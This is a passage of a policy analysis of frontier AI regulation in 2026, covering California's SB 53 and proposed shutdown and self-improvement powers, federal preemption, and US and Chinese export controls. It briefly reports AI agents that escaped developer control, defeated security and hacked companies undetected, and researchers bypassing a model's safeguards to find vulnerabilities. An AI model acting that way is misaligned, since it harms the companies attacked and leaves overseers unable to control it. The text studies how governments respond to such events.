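Still, SB 53 gave the legislature somewhere to start. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI with little success, but in California, an official whose office handled incident reports had to say publicly, less than four weeks after the attack became known, whether it counted as a reportable incident. The official's answer focused a general worry about rogue AI on a few lines of a statute, which legislators know how to amend. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger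 SB 53.

The legislature could fix part of the problem simply by removing the injury condition from the loss-of-control category, which would almost certainly make the attack on Hugging Face reportable. Arnold and Llerena want a broader trigger, because companies can argue about what "loss of control" means. They would have developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose safety and security failures. They also want agencies to be able to refine the rules and investigate. Without the power to investigate, Cal OES would have had to take OpenAI's word for how many losses of control there were, even if the company had reported every one.

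## Is California turning reporting into limits, and would federal law allow it?

On November 18, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state adopt two powers that no American state has. Officials could order a company to shut down a dangerous AI model in an emergency, and they could cap recursive self-improvement. Either power would limit frontier AI if officials used it on a leading model. The recommendations have no force unless the legislature enacts them.

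### From the veto to the state report

The legislature had already voted for strong powers in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would also have required the Government Operations Agency to update the computation threshold by regulation. A new board would have had to approve the agency's regulations, according to the legislature's digest.

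OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener in August 2024 that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He said regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The R Street Institute, in *California's AI Contradiction*, argues that Newsom has since violated this standard by signing a stringent order on AI without the analysis to support it. The veto led to an expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53.

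Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. In July 2025 the bill still let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. By September the legislature had removed the audits and replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, according to a second Assembly analysis.

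In August 2026, after that summer's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had fought SB 1047 two years earlier. OpenAI had clear reasons to ask, since it was facing questions from legislators and a stronger law would also bind its competitors. The request still shows how an existing law can change what companies are willing to support. In 2024 OpenAI faced a new and untested regime, but by 2026 it already had staff to comply with the law it wanted amended.

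In early September, Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, private bodies that examine AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and rules on their independence. Webster (2026) reported in June, in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, that the two sponsors were working together on standards for third-party assessment. The two bills were among the first Newsom signed from a large batch of AI legislation, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

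On September 18 came the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027 for a second task, apparently the auditor registry. It also told the agency to report by November 16 on the feasibility of four changes to state law:

- requiring large frontier developers to have verification organizations on site, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations,
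- having those organizations verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments,
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works,
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

According to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The agency finished its 85-page report almost on time, with advice from four outside experts and Cal OES.

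### What the state would be able to do

The agency's recommendations go further than the governor's September questions. The governor had asked about a kill switch that companies would build, and the agency recommended that the state also have the power to order its use. The recommendations also cover recursive self-improvement, which the governor had not asked about.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 recommendations |
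|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Written by the developer, with a legal duty to take reasonable care | Written by the developer | Minimum standards set by the state |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement | Developer must have a verified protocol, and the state may order its use |
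| Power to forbid | No release at unreasonable risk | None | Emergency orders; a cap on recursive self-improvement |

**Baseline standards.** Under SB 53, each company decides which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them. The state would now set minimum standards that every company must meet, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an official summary of the report. Like building codes, these standards would always apply, even if nothing had gone wrong.

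The strength of these standards would depend on what the state put in them. A standard might require companies to encrypt model weights, which is a safety rule but not a frontier limit. It might instead forbid the release of any model that can carry out a major cyberattack on its own, which would be a capability limit. If an agency wrote the standards as regulations, a company could challenge them in a California court, where a judge would ask whether the agency had stayed within the statute and whether the rule was reasonably necessary to carry out the statute. McNerney has proposed a bill to establish safety standards and make evaluations mandatory.

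Independent verification organizations would test models at every stage, including training. This would fill one of the largest gaps in SB 53, since Cal OES now learns about a model only from a quarterly summary that the developer writes. An evaluator inside the company could watch a training run as it happened and see how staff were using the unfinished model.

In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praises the report and notes that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and who pays the verifiers. That choice could determine whether the system works, because companies that choose their own verifiers can drop a strict one, a familiar problem with credit-rating agencies and financial auditors. In the same collection, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party auditing, supports a recommendation to count a company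 as a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. This would cover well-funded start-ups with no products to sell, which now face lighter requirements under SB 53.

A failed test would not by itself stop a model. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, lists a state power to require corrective action among the proposals, so an official would have to issue an order based on the verifier's finding. The company could contest that order in court. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, points out that an external review is not independent if the reviewers see only what the laboratory selects.

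**Emergency shutdown.** Each company would have to write a protocol for containing and shutting down its models, and an independent party would verify it. State officials could then order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The hard part is deciding what counts as an emergency. Bureau of AI observes that this is a matter of judgment and can't be measured, so whoever holds the power will have to decide under pressure. A legislature could help by listing events that count, such as a model running on computers its developer does not control. Bullock had expected the kill-switch idea to be silly but found the report useful on how such powers should work.

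The legislature would also have to name the decision-maker. Cal OES is on call day and night for disasters, but it would need technical advice within hours. The Government Operations Agency will know the verifiers but has no experience handling emergencies.

Court review would probably come after the shutdown. In 1908 the US Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food it believed was spoiled without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Similarly, California's Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies that adopt its emergency procedure issue a temporary decision when there is immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare. The agency must begin a full proceeding within ten days, and the company can go to court straight away. The legislature could put AI orders under that procedure or write a new one. Either way, the official would need to show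 the judge some evidence of danger, and there might not be much without good incident reports or an evaluator on site.

California may already have a cruder version of this power. The California Emergency Services Act lets a governor who has proclaimed a state of emergency issue binding orders and commandeer private property. The emergencies it lists include cyberterrorism, along with fires, floods and epidemics. A governor could plausibly invoke it against AI agents that were attacking hospitals. It would be a poor basis for stopping a training run that had not hurt anyone, for much the same reason that China's Emergency Response Law would be.

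A shutdown order also works only on computers the developer controls. It would not stop an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, and it would come too late if the developer learned from a victim that it had lost control, as OpenAI did in July.

The most ambitious proposal would let the state cap both the development and the use of AI that improves itself (recursive self-improvement). It is also the closest to the frontier limits that campaigners want. The official summary describes the danger as a model that can design its own successor without human input. Bullock read the proposal as an outright ban.

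A law would need a much better definition than that. If "without human input" means what it seems to, a company could escape the cap by having one engineer approve each step. If the law instead covered any AI system that speeds up AI research, it would apply to systems already in use, as the Sanders and Casar bill might. A workable rule would probably have to set a numerical limit somewhere in between, such as a cap on the computing power AI agents may use for research that no person has reviewed. No agency has tried to measure this.

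The agency seems aware of the problem. It also wants companies to be more open about how far they have automated their AI research, and AVERI agrees with the agency that monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement should be the verifiers' first priority. Officials could impose the cap once they understood what it would limit. If they imposed it earlier, a company would have a strong argument in court that the rule was too vague to obey, since the US Constitution requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid.

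Senator Josh Becker has proposed a separate bill to regulate the pace of AI development. CalMatters, the Sacramento news site, describes the bill as the first of its kind.

### Who would pass it, and when

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of this will fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. In September, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither Becerra nor the Republican candidate, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, including two of the requirements Newsom had just called for.

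By November Becerra had won and changed tone. Becerra said California has the country's first frontier AI safety law but "does not yet have the strongest", and that this "begins to change in January". Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

That list covers most of the report but leaves out the cap on recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Becerra's promise to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to" may leave room for it. So far, though, he has endorsed stopping a dangerous model in an emergency but has not promised to stop companies from building more dangerous ones.

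On December 1 Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that Newsom planned another executive order for the following week so that agencies could begin the administrative work before the bills pass. Newsom would like a special session of the legislature, which would let the laws take effect sooner. But the new legislature is seated on December 7, so Becerra will more likely be the one to decide whether to call the session.

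A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, nearly a year and a half after the attack on Hugging Face. It could take effect sooner if it passed in a special session or included an urgency clause, which needs two-thirds of each house. Even if a law passed in January, the state would not have to publish its criteria for verifiers until May. The legislature could give officials the emergency power first, but they would hold it for some months before anyone independent was in place to tell them when to use it.

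### What did SB 53 contribute?

The wording of Newsom's September 2026 order is the best evidence that SB 53 mattered. Its questions are about "large frontier developers", their safety frameworks and risk assessments, and the definition of critical safety incidents, all of which SB 53 created or defined. An official who wanted verified frameworks in 2024 would first have had to make companies write them, but Newsom could simply ask whether someone should check them.

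The California Legislature also found in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

But the order does not list SB 53 among its reasons. Newsom cites people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons, and agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. A confidential report to Cal OES may have influenced the recommendations, but nobody has said so. SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence for later policy, as Ziosi and colleagues describe, but in the law's first year the evidence that persuaded the governor seems to have come from elsewhere.

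The strongest powers also have other origins. The kill switch and outside audits were in SB 1047. The verification organizations come from SB 813, which a California Assembly analysis discusses alongside SB 53 and the state board that oversees accountants, which suggests that legislators had professional auditors in mind. Reports under SB 53 go to Cal OES, but the Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations and will certify the verifiers. SB 1047 would have put that same agency in charge of the computation threshold.

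SB 1047 is also evidence that a legislature can pass limits on frontier AI before the state has a system to administer them. When Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, California had no frontier AI regulator, no reporting channel and no definition of a frontier developer. The legislature still passed it in under seven months, with a shutdown requirement and a ban on some releases. The governor vetoed it for reasons that had little to do with the lack of a regulator or reporting channel.

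Under SB 1047, the state would have had to appoint a board, write regulations and find qualified auditors while companies were already training models under the law. California has now begun some of that work before adopting the limits. SB 53 therefore probably saves time on drafting and enforcement, perhaps several months, while doing little to settle whether there should be a limit at all. The incidents, and the change of mind among companies that had helped to defeat SB 1047, did more to settle that.

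### Federal law

Any of the proposed powers could be challenged in court, and Congress could remove them altogether. Preemption is the legal objection most dangerous to the state.

#### Preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law. If the federal government ordered a company to keep a model running for the military and California ordered the company to shut it down, the federal order would prevail. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

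The president can't cancel state AI laws alone. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order itself didn't cancel any state law. The task force can argue that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law, but a judge has to agree.

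Congress has come close to restricting state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. On June 4, 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about advanced AI.

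That phrase would affect some of California's plans more than others. A cap on recursive self-improvement targets development almost by definition, and so do tests during training. An order to switch off a model that is attacking people's computers looks more like a rule about use and might survive, which would leave the state able to respond to emergencies but not to prevent them.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would also override state AI laws, but in exchange would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Someone who wants a limit on frontier AI from any government might reasonably prefer this to anything California can do.

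The newest federal proposals would leave states more room to set their own rules. On November 19 Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the federal government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it a floor, meaning states could adopt stronger protections. Bureau of AI describes an updated FRONTIER Act that would also set a federal floor, create an Office of AI Security and penalize companies over near misses. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's plan or treat it as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

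Congress has passed none of these as of early December 2026, so federal law still leaves California free to legislate. Congress could end that with a single clause in a bill. A company planning around a California limit would have to consider that the limit might not last.

#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A developer could argue that an AI model is a single national product, so a California shutdown order would in practice shut it down for everyone.

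California has a good precedent on its side. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand a voter-approved California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa would have to rebuild their barns or give up Californian customers. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is invalid just because it has large effects in other states.

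A rule barring companies from offering a model in California unless it meets state standards looks a lot like the pork law. The state's position is weaker if a company trains a model in Texas and never sells it in California, because there is no local sale to regulate. The justices in *Ross* also disagreed about how to weigh burdens on commerce, which gives a developer some room to challenge a rule. The state would be safest regulating what companies sell to Californians and what their staff do in California offices.

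#### Free speech

A First Amendment challenge might threaten the existing reporting rules more than the new limits, because courts are suspicious of laws that compel people to speak. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centers against a California law requiring them to display certain notices. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

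SB 53 requires companies to publish their views on catastrophic risk, so a developer could make a similar complaint. The state would answer that a safety framework is technical information about a product and does not force anyone to take a side in a political controversy. The state's argument seems stronger, though nobody has tested it on SB 53.

A shutdown order doesn't compel speech, so the developer would have to argue that running the model, or publishing its weights, is itself speech. That argument has some basis, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But the court also recognized that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and governments have more freedom to regulate what code does. An order based on the danger of a cyberattack would therefore stand a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, while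 one based on a chatbot's opinions would not.

#### Leaving California

Companies could also avoid the law by moving out of California, as OpenAI warned in 2024. Much of the hardware is already outside the state. Some of the largest AI data centers are in Texas and Tennessee, where land and power are easier to get. A California rule that applied only to computers in California would not cover most large training runs.

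SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what the company trains, not where its computers are, and a limit could do the same. A company could move its training runs out of California more easily than its people. According to Newsom's September order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies were in California more than eight months after SB 53 took effect. This is only weak evidence that limits would not drive them out, since SB 53 costs them little. A cap on a company's most valuable research would give it a much stronger reason to leave.

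If a company left California but kept selling there, California could still regulate the models it sold in the state. The cap on recursive self-improvement would be the easiest rule to escape, because it covers internal research that a company need never sell. A company could move that research team to Nevada and keep the rest of its business in San Francisco. If New York and Illinois copied the cap, as they copied SB 53, companies would have fewer places to move such teams, but only a federal law would cover every state.

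## Which powers did Washington and Beijing use when they restricted advanced models in 2026?

Washington and Beijing both used export controls, the laws on what companies may send or share abroad, which both countries had before they had rules on AI. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide, three days after releasing them. In October, China proposed controls on how companies may move advanced AI technology abroad. Officials in neither country turned to registries or incident reports, which is evidence against the view that a worried government builds on them.

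### From a voluntary framework to an order

President Trump tried a voluntary approach first. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

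That is a capability threshold, which none of the state laws has. But developers are free to ignore the framework, since Section 3(c) of the order rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

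On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

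Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the danger justified the government's action. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government removed a model for an ability that was available in others.

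The government has given few details of its own assessment. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

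The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after 18 days in force, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1.

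By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for government testing. The June 2 order had only invited companies to cooperate in this way.

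### How an online service became an export

Lutnick's order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. The regulations under that law also cover "deemed exports". For example, if a company in California gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its California office, this counts as an export to Canada.

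BIS can privately require a licence for a particular transaction, without writing a public rule, by sending the company an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and they have often preceded broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

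The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Applying these powers to a chatbot was new. People who use Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers, while the weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

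To restrict users, Commerce had to treat access to the model as a "release" of its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for this, which is distillation. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access may leak some of the technology. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But a skilled engineer can also partly reconstruct source code from compiled software, and the regulations don't treat sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

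*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another possible legal basis. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be a controlled export. That could justify a ban on particular answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. The military intelligence power also fits badly, because the regulations limit it to a short list of countries, while the letter applied to every foreign national.

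On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what would make it lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments.

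On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. The legal case for the controls looks weak, except perhaps for controls on the model weights themselves. That made little difference in June, because Anthropic complied within hours despite disagreeing with the order, and a company facing criminal penalties can't easily wait for a court to rule.

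### OpenAI waits for permission it did not need

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while the Anthropic models were offline. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, asked it to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it offered the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

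No law required OpenAI to wait for that clearance. Hogue-Spears reports that a White House official insisted "no such permission is required or granted". According to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, Sam Altman told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", and the company wrote that such a process should not become the default.

OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because it had been working with the administration on the release, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler was fairly open about the connection. When asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June 2 order.

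The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, similarly calls the Anthropic order the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier. The US arrangement fairly closely resembles China's generative AI filing, which is effectively a licence.

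The American version is harder to plan for because outsiders don't know the threshold or the grounds for holding a model back. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use this secrecy to favour a friendly company, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election. That worry is plausible, since the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

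### The reporting rule that Trump revoked

The federal government once had its own AI rules to build on. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, to require reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, how they protected the model weights, and their safety test results. They also had to report large computing clusters. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly.

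This would have been very useful to anyone planning a compute limit, because companies had to report their plans as well as their finished models. Neither SB 53 nor the Chinese filing rules require them to report plans.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the notes to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. BIS never finalised its rule requiring quarterly reports. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could demand the reports again as long as Congress keeps renewing that law. But companies would have to start reporting afresh, and officials would have to rebuild whatever expertise they had gained in using the reports.

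The Trump administration also gave up a second tool, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". When Lutnick wanted to control an AI model thirteen months later, the list no longer had an obvious entry for one, which is partly why Commerce had to rely on a private letter and a strained reading of the word "release".

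Both tools were easy to remove because they covered only AI and rested on a president's or a department's decision. The Export Control Reform Act is a statute, and BIS uses it for chips, aircraft parts and much else, so a president who dislikes AI regulation has no reason to get rid of it. SB 53 falls in between, because a governor can't cancel it, but it covers only AI and Congress could override it.

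### Beijing's export catalogue

Chinese officials also considered new restrictions in the summer of 2026. The Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to three people familiar with the talks cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The state planning agency attended. Their account does not mention the CAC.

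Participants discussed limits on closed and open models. One source said officials also talked about making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and about restricting who may fund AI start-ups. In April, the planning agency had already ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders.

At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had suggested something closer to the latent-capacity idea. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Companies would only have to file a record for basic tools, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would not be released to the public, or would stay inside China. A ban on public release would add a frontier limit to a filing system, but so far it is only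 a proposal by scholars.

On October 16, the Chinese government published a draft revision of its export catalogue, a long-standing list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added the technology behind personalised recommendations to the list. The new draft would add controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Comments on the draft closed on November 15.

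The controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, for example on a foreign customer's servers, but not when foreigners use the same model through the Chinese company's API, website or app. Alibaba could therefore keep selling access to a controlled model in Brazil but might need a licence to install it there.

| | Washington's June order | Beijing's October draft |
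|---|---|---|
| Covers | Two models from one company | 23 kinds of AI technology |
| Use over the internet by foreigners | Needs a licence | Exempt |
| Technology that is already public | Arguably exempt under older regulations | Exempt |
| Status | Lifted after 18 days | Draft, with registration in the meantime |
| Training at home | Not covered | Not covered |

The exemption for online access is slightly at odds with one of the ministry's reasons for the draft, preventing the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. A hacker abroad could ask a Chinese model for such software through its API. But the company running the service can monitor users and cut them off, which it can't do once a customer has a copy of the model. The exemption also lets Chinese companies keep their foreign sales.

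The draft rules are lighter on open-weight models. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and open-source releases would have simplified licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes these licences as automatic. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the day the draft appeared, before the rules were final.

Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. No other source seems to confirm this. If the announcement is accurate, registration took less than a week, unless the companies had started before the draft came out. By comparison, the generative AI filing usually takes months.

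Registration at that speed is probably a formality, but the algorithm registry also began as one. The Commerce Ministry has now begun a record of which companies release which models abroad. It also issues licences for restricted technology. If it decided a future open-weight model was too dangerous to publish, it could refuse a licence it now grants automatically. That would be a stronger tool against an open release than anything the CAC has.

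### Neither government stopped anyone from training a model

Both governments restricted who may have a model, but not its development. An American company exports nothing if it trains a model on its own computers, with American staff, and uses it only in-house. The same is true of a Chinese company that trains a model in Hangzhou and keeps it there.

The June order restricted work inside Anthropic in one way, by barring its foreign employees from using the two models. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government. Such a control might badly delay a training run if applied to an unfinished model. It would still be poorly suited to enforcing a compute limit, since a company with enough citizens and permanent residents on the team could continue training at any scale.

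Washington limits computing power for foreign developers, while American developers can train models as large as they like. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 aims to stop companies from circumventing existing chip controls, according to the BIS press release (2026). Chinese companies could do so by renting advanced chips in other countries' data centers. Data centers now need a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The licence requirement applies to the use of the chips, so BIS does not have to argue, as it did with Fable 5, that remote computing is itself an export.

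These events are evidence against treating registration and disclosure as the natural starting point for limits. The warning about Fable 5 came from researchers at Amazon, not from a filing, and there is no sign that reports under SB 53 played any part. Lutnick restricted a frontier model three days after its release without an AI statute, a registry or a list of covered developers, which suggests that a government can act without years of AI-specific preparation.

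They could reply that he did it badly. The department published no standard for lifting the order. It could not separate dangerous users from harmless ones, and companies that depended on the models lost them overnight. It also singled out one company's models for an ability that Anthropic said much weaker models also had. Anthropic's nearly two years of work with government testers helped to end the episode, because CAISI had people who could examine the new safeguards within days. A department with more testers and a clear threshold might not have needed to switch the models off.

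The June order is much better evidence for another kind of latent capacity, which lies in broad legal powers that a government already uses for other things. Export control law let Lutnick issue prohibitions that took effect immediately and carried serious penalties. The strong version of the latent-capacity claim, that a government could impose limits within weeks, turned out to be true of the United States, though the claim's defenders had a different tool in mind.

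It is uncertain how well that tool would work a second time. Like the shutdown orders proposed in California, it could not recall an open-weight model. It also led to a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. A company that had checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and since June every developer has had a reason to start checking.

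## What would have to be added to make either system a working limit?

A compute limit is the simplest frontier limit to write, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois already contain a number for one. To enforce it, officials need to be able to work out how much computation a company is doing:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it sustains in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

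### How big is a run at the threshold?

If a company uses chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 29,000 chips, and a run of 10^27 takes about 290,000.

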